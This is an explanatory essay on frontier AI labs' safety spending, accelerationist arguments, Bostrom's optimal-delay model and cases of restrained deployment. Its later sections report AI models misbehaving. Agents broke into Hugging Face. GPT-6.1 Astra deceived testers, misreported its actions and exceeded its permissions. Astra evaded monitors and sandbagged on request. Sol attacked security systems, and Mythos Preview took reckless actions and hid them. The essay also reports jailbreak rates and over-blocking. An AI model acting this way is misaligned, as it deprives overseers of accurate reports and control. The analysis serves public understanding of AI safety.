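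Trout's first AI example is hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts. These discourage banks and other cautious customers from relying on AI, so a lab that fixed the problem would gain a large advantage. Competition should therefore produce plenty of research on it. Preventing a rare catastrophe, by contrast, gives a lab no reliable advantage over its rivals. Start-ups also have to survive in the short term. If a lab is losing money and must show rapid growth, falling behind this year may look more dangerous than a disaster that might never come.

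Trout cites reports of rushed tests, the closure of OpenAI's superalignment team and a survey of machine-learning experts as evidence that labs neglect such risks. In the survey, 70% thought safety research deserved more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, fewer people chose "much more", although the combined share hardly changed. Trout takes this as a sign that the experts were most worried about catastrophic risks. That is plausible, but the answers are opinions about priorities across the field and don't show what any lab spent.

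Trout proposes making the labs buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer or one that they own together. Such an insurer would have no stake in which lab won the race and would benefit from research that made all of them safer. American car insurers similarly fund a joint institute that publishes crash ratings and develops safer technology. But Trout concedes that an insurer wouldn't pay for speculative new ways of building AI if they had no bearing on its customers' existing products. Insurance would probably help research on evaluations and on controlling untrustworthy models, while leaving theoretical work to governments and donors.

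Labs could deal with spillovers more directly by sharing the work. If the four labs in the table split the cost, each would pay 2.5 and gain 4. Felstead proposes that they pool computing power and test one another's models, which Anthropic and OpenAI did in a 2025 pilot. Felstead worries that labs are discouraged from this by fear of American competition law, and wants Congress or regulators to say what is allowed. Altman told other labs in September 2026 that they needn't wait for an exemption before starting to build public confidence in their safety, which suggests that the law hinders some kinds of cooperation less than others.

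### What the labs publish

Counts of the labs' papers partly support Trout's claim of neglect. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers on large-scale misuse and accidents, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. Interpretability and improving human feedback were the most common approaches. The companies had published little or nothing on safety by design, the dangers of many AI systems interacting, or model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them. Delaney and colleagues expected commercial incentives to encourage little research on these three subjects.

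That forecast has a mixed record. Anthropic published experiments on deceptive models later in 2024 and afterwards, so a lab did pay for work with no obvious sales value. Interpretability's strong showing also fits Trout's argument poorly, because it had few commercial uses at the time. The neglect of interacting systems looks worse now that OpenAI's agents have worked together to attack Hugging Face.

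A larger count of papers conflicts with Trout in another way. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025. It found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. It also found gaps in research on problems after release, including hallucinations, persuasion and addictive features. If competition made labs study the problems that annoyed their customers, we would expect many papers on hallucinations.

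The most likely explanation is that labs keep some of their most commercially useful research to themselves. A method that reduces hallucinations is a trade secret, whereas a paper about a deceptive model can attract recruits and reassure regulators. Paper counts may therefore overstate the share of safety research that has little to do with the product. Labs might also withhold security research so that attackers can't learn from it. Counting papers also gives a weekend project the same weight as one that used thousands of chips. The counts are enough to establish that labs fund some long-term research, but not whether they fund enough of it.

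### The 2024 "safetywashing" study

If labs fund safety work that produces a score, it matters whether the score measures safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They combined dozens of language models' results on standard capability tests into one number per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures the most variation between models. That average captured about three-quarters of that variation.

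They then checked whether more capable models also did better on safety tests, using rank correlation. For n models, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test. Two of the models differ by one place between the rankings, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 0.9. A lab could then raise its safety score just by building a more capable model.

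Scores on roughly half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Scores on tests of social bias correlated with it much less. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. Small choices in measurement could change the result. For example, more capable models did better on the Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but that match hardly improved.

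Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They recommended that researchers report how closely scores on a new safety test track capability, and that the field concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve anyway. Tests that closely track capability still have value, because a truthful model is better than an untruthful one, whatever made it truthful. But safety funders who pay for such a gain may be paying for something that capability work would have produced regardless.

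The models in the study are now old, and labs have turned to tests that follow what agents do over long tasks. Greater capability hasn't been enough to do well on some of these. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its weaker predecessors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces its models' break-ins partly to two faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both in documents published with earlier models, so it had found and measured the problems before they caused an incident, but hadn't fixed them. A better test would not have been enough without the money and time to act on its results.

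### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to solve superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran alignment research. OpenAI gave them four years and promised them "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

The pledge of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only what the company had secured by then. If the company's total doubled, the pledge would amount to 10% of the new total, and after another doubling, 5%. It was also unclear whether the team would get a fifth of the secured computing power each year or a fifth in all, spread over four years, which would be only 5% a year even before any growth.

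The team didn't get even that, according to about half a dozen people who told Fortune in May 2024 that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI that month, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining staff into other research groups, so it didn't stop alignment research altogether.

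This is the best-documented case of a lab depriving long-term safety research of resources, and it fits the selection mechanism well. The team worked on systems that didn't yet exist, had no product to ship and competed for chips with teams that had products. The accounts come mainly from people who had reason to be disappointed, and OpenAI has never published figures showing how much the team received.

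The 20% figure came up again in August 2026, this time as the approximate computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI has promised not to pass that cost on to customers. The company could evidently find the computing power once its own agents had broken into another company. But the monitoring protects the models OpenAI is training now, whereas the superalignment team was supposed to prepare for later ones.

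### Automated safety research

The superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, and then run many copies of it. The idea outlasted the team, and it suits a lab in a hurry because the lab can use money and chips to produce safety research without spending years training new scientists. Improvements to the lab's main product also improve its automated researchers.

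Anthropic tested a simple version in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) by giving a model a hidden flaw and having an AI agent look for it. A single investigation found the cause 13% of the time, and combining many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Anthropic's filter-testing system, finished in October 2026, applies similar automation to a practical problem.

Both tasks have answers that someone can check, but much alignment research doesn't. A thousand agents can search for a flaw that researchers planted, but a proof that a future system will stay honest may rest on an assumption that nobody thought to question. Automation is therefore likely to speed up the measurable work that already gets funded, and it could leave theory further behind. It also means trusting AI systems to do research on whether they can be trusted. People can limit that problem by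 checking the results, but checking becomes the bottleneck if the agents work much faster than people, as it did with AI-written code.

### Anthropic's staff transfers

In late 2026, Anthropic moved people as well as computing power. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams build models and make them cheaper to run, so the transfers probably slowed the company somewhat.

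Anthropic doesn't appear to have given the transfers as a share of its staff, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Mint puts its revenue per employee over the previous year at $6.6 million, which implies about 5,300 employees. If "dozens" means about 50, the two groups together make up roughly 3% of employees. They must be a larger share of its technical staff.

Much of their work also protects the business. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and was moving sensitive models to restricted computing clusters. This makes it harder for a hostile state to steal a dangerous model or for a competitor to steal Anthropic's methods. Staff were also revising training data and tasks to improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company will try keeping each new frontier model out of work on more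 capable successors for 14 days. During that time, its safety and security researchers can use the model if Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use.

thezvi had read Anthropic's October prospectus as playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The transfers and the delay to its next model support him, at least for a few months. Investors didn't visibly object. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, though a single day's price could reflect many other things.

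### The case for safety work that helps the product

Safety work is not suspect just because it makes money. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, and a model that invents medical advice can hurt someone today. thezvi, one of the sharper critics of Anthropic's optimism, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside their economic and social effects. Commercial value also gives a safeguard some protection when budgets shrink, because a manager can't easily cancel work that gives customers the reliability they want.

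Labs also argue that serious safety research needs frontier models. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable systems. For example, researchers could not have used the chatbots of 2022 to study how hundreds of skilled agents plan a break-in. Anthropic gave this as a reason for not stopping while rivals continue.

The argument that safety research needs frontier models is strong for only some of that research. Most of the experiments on compressed models used small open ones and found faults that a lab would want to know about. Mathematical work may need no large model at all. Outsiders can study a frontier model if its developer gives them enough access, so not every safety-minded lab has to build its own. Research that does need a frontier model doesn't necessarily need a new one every few weeks, and a lab could spend longer studying the one it already has.

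### What budget data would settle

A single figure for safety spending would be of little use, because a lab could raise it by reclassifying the budget of the team that designs its chatbot's personality. A breakdown of the staff hours and computing power used on each project would be more useful. Someone outside the lab should sort the projects into work the lab needs to sell its current product, protection that customers don't pay for against present dangers, and research on severe risks from future systems.

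Even if work on future risks received a tiny share of resources, that wouldn't prove competition was to blame. The lab might have too few good ideas or too few people able to pursue them. Records of rejected proposals would help distinguish these explanations. Money was the obstacle if managers kept refusing chips to promising safety projects while giving them to product teams, but not if the safety teams left computing power unused.

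The best test would be to check whether long-term safety projects lost staff or chips in the weeks after a lab suddenly fell behind, and regained them once the lab was ahead again. The lead on the Epoch index changes often enough to provide many such cases. If the pattern held, the case against competition would be strong. Embedded evaluators with access to the records could check this without publishing any lab's secrets.

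## What is the case for moving fast?

The best argument for moving fast is that waiting isn't safe either. People die every day of diseases that AI might help cure, China continues to develop AI, and some dangers may appear only once a system is in use. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Most of them are much stronger objections to a ten-year pause than to a six-week one.

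### Accelerationist thought

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took shape online in 2022, when the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* identifies Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing and AI at Google X and then founded a computing start-up.

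*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from physics. It argues that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and turn it into entropy, and that life and intelligence are especially good at this. Capitalism is too, because it moves resources to the organisations that use them best. The paper also draws on evolution, where a population adapts faster when its members vary more. Regulators have only crude models of a chaotic economy, so their rules tend to reduce variety and slow adaptation. Jezos and bayeslord would let markets find the uses of a new technology. They also have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they don't require the intelligence of the future to be human.

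But a physical tendency doesn't determine what people should want. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because the patient's body would return nutrients to the ecosystem. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast a process should run. The evolutionary argument is better, but evolution can build on failures only if something survives them. The argument therefore supports running many experiments with limited losses, not one that could harm everybody. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses the philosophy as a thin veneer on the technology industry's old impulses. That may be true of some followers, but it doesn't refute the argument.

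In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) relies more on economics. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and trusts markets to direct it. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. If that holds for AI, a lab that considers only its own profit will move too slowly, because it ignores nearly all the value it creates.

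In models of an AI race, labs move too fast because they ignore most of the harm they could do. Labs could also move too slowly because they ignore benefits to outsiders, and both effects can operate at once. Which is larger depends on whether outsiders gain more from getting AI a month sooner than they lose from the added danger. We can't determine that for AI from an average over past technologies.

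Accelerationism had become a political force by early 2025. Marketplace's *For some “AI accelerationists,” the goal is superhuman intelligence ASAP* (2025) reported that its followers regarded regulation as unnecessary, and that the declaration from that year's Paris AI summit omitted large-scale risks. According to Leicht's *Failing the Future*, accelerationists then sought a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal law to replace them, and the White House pressed state legislatures not to act. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections), campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate responsible for New York's AI safety law.

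By spring 2026, according to Leicht, this had produced a draw, with neither a moratorium nor substantial regulation. He wants the pro-technology side to survive but thinks its tactics are failing. The attacks on Bores brought him attention and donations. Stalling also leaves accelerationists without proposals of their own, so other people will write the rules when voters eventually demand them.

### What delay costs in lives

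The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder". If AI eventually prevented only one death in ten, and a six-week delay at the frontier set back every cure by six weeks, the delay would still lead to about 714,000 additional deaths.

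Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen by asking who was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and added that AI could also end lives. Labs could, in principle, slow work on their general models and keep building specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Defenders of speed answer that a cure takes more than a discovery. More medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, which also needed an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale. AI agents that can do many kinds of work might speed up research, manufacturing and delivery together, which a specialised tool can't do. However, this breadth also makes them dangerous.

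A better reply is that AI capability may not be what limits how soon patients get new treatments. Bostrom himself expects AI just short of human level to reduce deaths slowly, because treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach people worldwide. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, a six-week delay to a model may cause few deaths. The full figure of 714,000 deaths applies only if every later step has to wait for the model. Whether it does probably varies between diseases, and nobody has measured it.

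### Bostrom's calculation of the best delay

Bostrom's paper surprised many readers because he had spent much of his career warning about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He now compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

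(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years, and it would be 33% if AI added only 20 years to people's lives.

People can also wait, since safety research can lower the risk. In Bostrom's next model, each year of waiting carries a 2.5% risk of dying from ordinary causes, and research removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk each year. The table shows the probability that an average person survives both the wait and the launch if the AI risk starts at 20%.

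| Wait before launch | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | Research removes 10% a year | Research removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 year | 78.2% | 80.0% | 87.8% |
| 2 years | 76.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |
| 3 years | 74.8% | 79.2% | 90.5% |
| 5 years | 71.5% | 77.8% | 87.7% |

Bostrom's formula for the best delay also counts the years that people live while they wait:

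t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk, m₀ is the death rate before launch (0.025) and m₁ is the death rate after it (0.0007). The speed of safety progress is r = −ln(1 − g), where g is the share of risk that research removes each year. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

For the table's three columns, the best delays are zero, eight months and 2.6 years. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. The best delay is also shorter when research is very fast, because most of the benefit comes early. It is 1.3 years if research removes 90% of the risk each year.

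The best time to launch superintelligence can depend heavily on what people value. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes 1% of it a year, the basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favors launching immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay is 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Adding a mild preference for a secure normal lifespan over a gamble on a very long one makes the best delay 4.4 years.

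The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's eight billion people. Bostrom gets a rate of 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die decades from now. Using the actual rate lengthens the best delay in the table's middle column from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the result still suggests waiting for years rather than months.

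Even Bostrom's conclusion includes some restraint. He expects safety research to progress fastest once a highly capable system exists and researchers can test it. He therefore suggests hurrying to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarised Bostrom as advising that a pause might make sense at the very end but would be risky. Bostrom adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

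The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations and most of what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of being killed in an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied in the discussion below his paper that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the right standard. He added that analysing a choice is different from deciding who should make it.

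Haggstrom's objection about consent is hard to answer. A patient who chooses surgery decides only for themselves, while a lab that launched superintelligence would decide for everyone, including people who had refused. Counting future people also greatly lowers the acceptable risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, but that selfish actors would accept a higher one.

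### Can policy look beyond the short term?

In 2003, Bostrom argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, because so many people might live in the future. Some accelerationists reply that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. Experts disagree about what a housing rule will do over 20 years, and voters wouldn't accept a terrible war for its supposed benefits in a billion years.

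These accelerationists also argue that an AI that destroyed humanity might go on to settle space. In that case, the deaths of eight billion people would be appalling but wouldn't end intelligent life. They conclude that policymakers should compare the people AI might kill with the people it might save.

On these terms, a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by 10 percentage points would save 800 million lives on average and lose at most 62 million. A ten-year delay that cut the probability by one point would save 80 million and lose up to 620 million. To break even, a delay must cut the probability by about 0.8 percentage points per year, or less if AI would prevent only some deaths. People who make this argument for speed usually believe that the risk is low and that delay would barely reduce it.

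Doubts about long-term prediction apply less to extinction, however. Most effects of a policy fade or become impossible to trace, but if everyone in a country is dead, it is easy to predict that the country will have no citizens in 2200. It is also far from certain that AI systems would have lives of any value.

People who make this argument also demand more certainty about AI's dangers than about its benefits. The forecasts that AI will cure ageing and that it will kill everyone are both about machines that don't yet exist, and neither has a record of success. Someone who dismisses the danger as speculative should discount the cures as well. It is still reasonable to ask people who want a delay how much risk each year of it would remove.

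### The rivalry with China

The Trump administration treats AI as a race that the United States must win, and it titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Supporters of this view argue that powerful AI will bring military and economic advantages, so it matters who gets it first. They say that if American labs slowed down alone, Chinese labs would carry on, and the world would face much the same dangers a little later, with an authoritarian government in the lead. Bostrom likewise warns that a pause could move development to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states.

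Amodei has said the American lead in AI is rarely more than six to 12 months, which fits Epoch AI's average of seven. A year-long pause by American labs alone would probably use it up. A six-week delay, the length Anthropic announced in November 2026, would use about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

American labs are much closer to one another than Chinese labs are to them, so a lab that delays a model for two months is more likely to be overtaken by another American company than by a Chinese one. If the US government slowed all American labs together for a few weeks, the country could keep its lead. Competition with China is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but not against a short delay shared by all American labs.

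Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, could create more room for caution. If the controls work, Chinese labs lack the computing power for much larger training runs, so they can't use an American pause to catch up quickly. The controls don't stop those labs from reading published research, training on American models' answers or stealing a finished model, so they protect a pause better if American labs also have strong security.

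The argument also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If neither country knows how to control a superintelligence, building one first brings no advantage. Bostrom sees little opportunity for one side to pause alone if the two are almost equally advanced, but thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle.

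### Unused chips and ideas

During a pause, chip factories keep working and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, labs can use the accumulated chips and methods, and capability may jump instead of rising steadily. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, a pause could last until anyone could build dangerous AI on a home computer.

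The longer the pause, the larger the jump. If AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months through a two-year pause, labs would resume with about 6.3 times as much. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, about the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for inference, the combined gain would be about 57-fold. During a six-week pause, computing capacity would grow by only 11%.

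But without the pause, labs would have used these chips sooner and reached the same capability earlier. People would lose the experience they would have gained with the systems in between, though the pause could still be worthwhile if researchers learned more from the extra time. Governments could also let training runs grow gradually after a pause. And companies that expected a long pause would order fewer chips, so the supply would grow more slowly.

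Better methods are harder to control than chips because they can spread in a short paper or in a researcher's head. The accumulation argument is therefore strongest against a long pause that stops training but not research or chip production, and then ends suddenly.

### Learning by building and deploying

Cars, planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer mainly because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Accelerationists expect the same of AI. They point out that language models have become better at following instructions and keeping to safety rules as millions of people have used them. They argue that researchers who paused to study future systems would have to guess which problems mattered.

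Some of the labs' experience supports this. OpenAI acted on GPT-4o's flattery only after releasing the model, and it built much better monitoring only after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

However, learning from accidents works only when people survive them and can undo most of the damage. The Hugging Face attack happened by accident during testing, so OpenAI learned about its agents without a public release. Learning also takes time, as Anthropic's slow laboratory trial of biological risk showed. If every model is obsolete before anyone has understood its faults, faster releases will cause more accidents without helping people learn more.

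This is therefore a good argument for deploying and closely studying systems whose failures would be limited, but it doesn't show that the next, more capable model should come sooner. Aviation authorities have learned from crashes partly by grounding planes until engineers understood the cause.

### The AI that firms already have

Slower progress in frontier AI might do most businesses little harm, because they have barely begun to use existing AI. An October 2026 opinion piece in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, makes this argument. It cites a Stanford survey in which 88% of organisations said they used AI somewhere in 2025, but use of AI agents was below 10% in almost every business function. It also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis estimate that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025.

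The main obstacle for these firms is their own organisation. They have to connect models to their data, redesign jobs and train managers, and a better model does little of this for them. Electricity similarly had a limited effect on factories until their owners rearranged them around electric motors. On this view, even a sudden pause in AI development would leave companies with years of useful work to do with existing models.

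The evidence is somewhat dated because AI is changing quickly. The National also cites a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, but they used tools from early 2025. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth suggests that some customers are finding uses for AI quickly. Hong's tests at Epoch showed that today's models still aren't good enough for other work. A firm waiting for more reliable models would lose something if progress slowed.

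Slow adoption of AI is a strong argument against the claim that a brief slowdown in its development would badly hurt the economy. A bank that needs two years to reorganise its work around an AI agent loses little if the next model is three months late, and could even benefit because its staff would have fewer new versions to test. Slow adoption is a weaker argument against the claim that a slowdown would delay cures, since a scientist may be able to use a better model on the day it appears.

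The labs would bear more of the cost than most of their customers, because they would still have to pay for the chips they had ordered.

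## What would restraint in deployment look like?

A lab that restrains deployment keeps developing a model but limits what the public can do with it. The lab can release the model late or in stages, sell it only to selected customers, block some of its abilities, or limit how much output it generates. These measures usually cost less than stopping training, because the lab's chips stay in use. They reduce the harm outsiders could do with the model, but not the harm the model could do inside the lab.

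### Staged release: GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it released only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Delaying the full release of GPT-2 did OpenAI little harm because it had no products to sell. The delay also had a limited effect because two Brown University graduates published their own full-size copy in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi wrote that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless but that the concern about releasing it was highly reasonable at the time.

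Releasing smaller versions of a model first lets a lab watch for misuse before it takes a larger risk. But this works only if the way people use the small version predicts how they will use the large one. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so a few months with little misuse of a small model may be falsely reassuring.

### Selected users: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but released it only to a small number of partners, solely for defensive work. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability could help attackers break into software as well as help defenders fix it, so Anthropic restricted access, although its safety policy didn't require it to.

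Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the programme through which the partners joined. Eleven organisations took part at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic expanded the programme to around 200 organisations in June, and that each new one had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

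The public waited about two months for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use for hacking and sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Restrictions on these dangerous abilities have lasted much longer and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, still applied to the latest Mythos model in November.

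Anthropic promised the partners up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits were worth less than a day's revenue, which was about $127 million in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also gave up sales to other customers, but it was short of chips and might not have been able to serve many more. The publicity probably made up for some of the loss. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic published a 244-page account of a model that most people couldn't buy.

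By the time of the announcement, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, but nobody knows how many attacks the delay prevented. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, worked with successive Claude models throughout 2026. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in Mozilla's scans, so fixing everything that one model finds doesn't make a program safe from the next.

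### Blocked capabilities: GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. In one test by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page.

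OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. A limited group of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users followed within days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reserved the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, with access for other defenders to follow. It gave no date for opening these abilities to everyone.

The block has several layers. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers check what users ask and what the model does. OpenAI gives users it considers high-risk a version that refuses more. In a test with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An 8.5% failure rate is still high against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance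 of success, the attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The other layers therefore have to catch much of what the model lets through.

OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a customer's software runs through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI also bore the cost of monitoring and took a competitive risk. In August, Anthropic was insisting that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, so the two companies could have ended up releasing models on different schedules as both prepared to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

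The early results were mixed. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, giving models very hard tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, and could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed. A better-behaved model may need less monitoring, but OpenAI would find it harder to notice if the good behaviour stopped.

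A lab can make blocking less annoying, as Anthropic has with its public models. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than none. Fable 5.2 also blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If so, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks inconvenienced people without making anyone safer.

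### A cancelled release: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it on 28 September. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately reported what it had done. It also exceeded its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

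Users missed out on a model that wrote better, handled complex jobs more independently and was less "lazy", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Jain described a trade-off between safety and these qualities, since OpenAI wants a model that keeps going when a task gets hard but still stays within its limits. Training that rewards persistence could easily produce a model that tries to work around a missing permission as it would any other obstacle.

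GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade. OpenAI also kept most of what it had paid for. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company planned to find the cause of the misbehaviour, correct it with more reinforcement learning, and build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. Investors weren't deterred either. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

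The cancellation is good evidence that a frontier lab will give up a planned product because the model misbehaves, even when a close rival is selling a competing one. It is weaker evidence about what a lab would do without public scrutiny, because OpenAI's agents had been in the news for months and a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that same week.

### Use inside the lab

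Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5. Before giving them access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage the company's internal systems, which it had never done before. Staff then used the model "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less supervision than earlier models had, according to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

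In rare cases, Mythos Preview took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and some early versions seemed to hide what they had done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that nearly all the severe incidents involved these earlier internal versions. Withholding the model from the public therefore did not reduce the risk during its most dangerous period. Release rules would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because it happened during a test.

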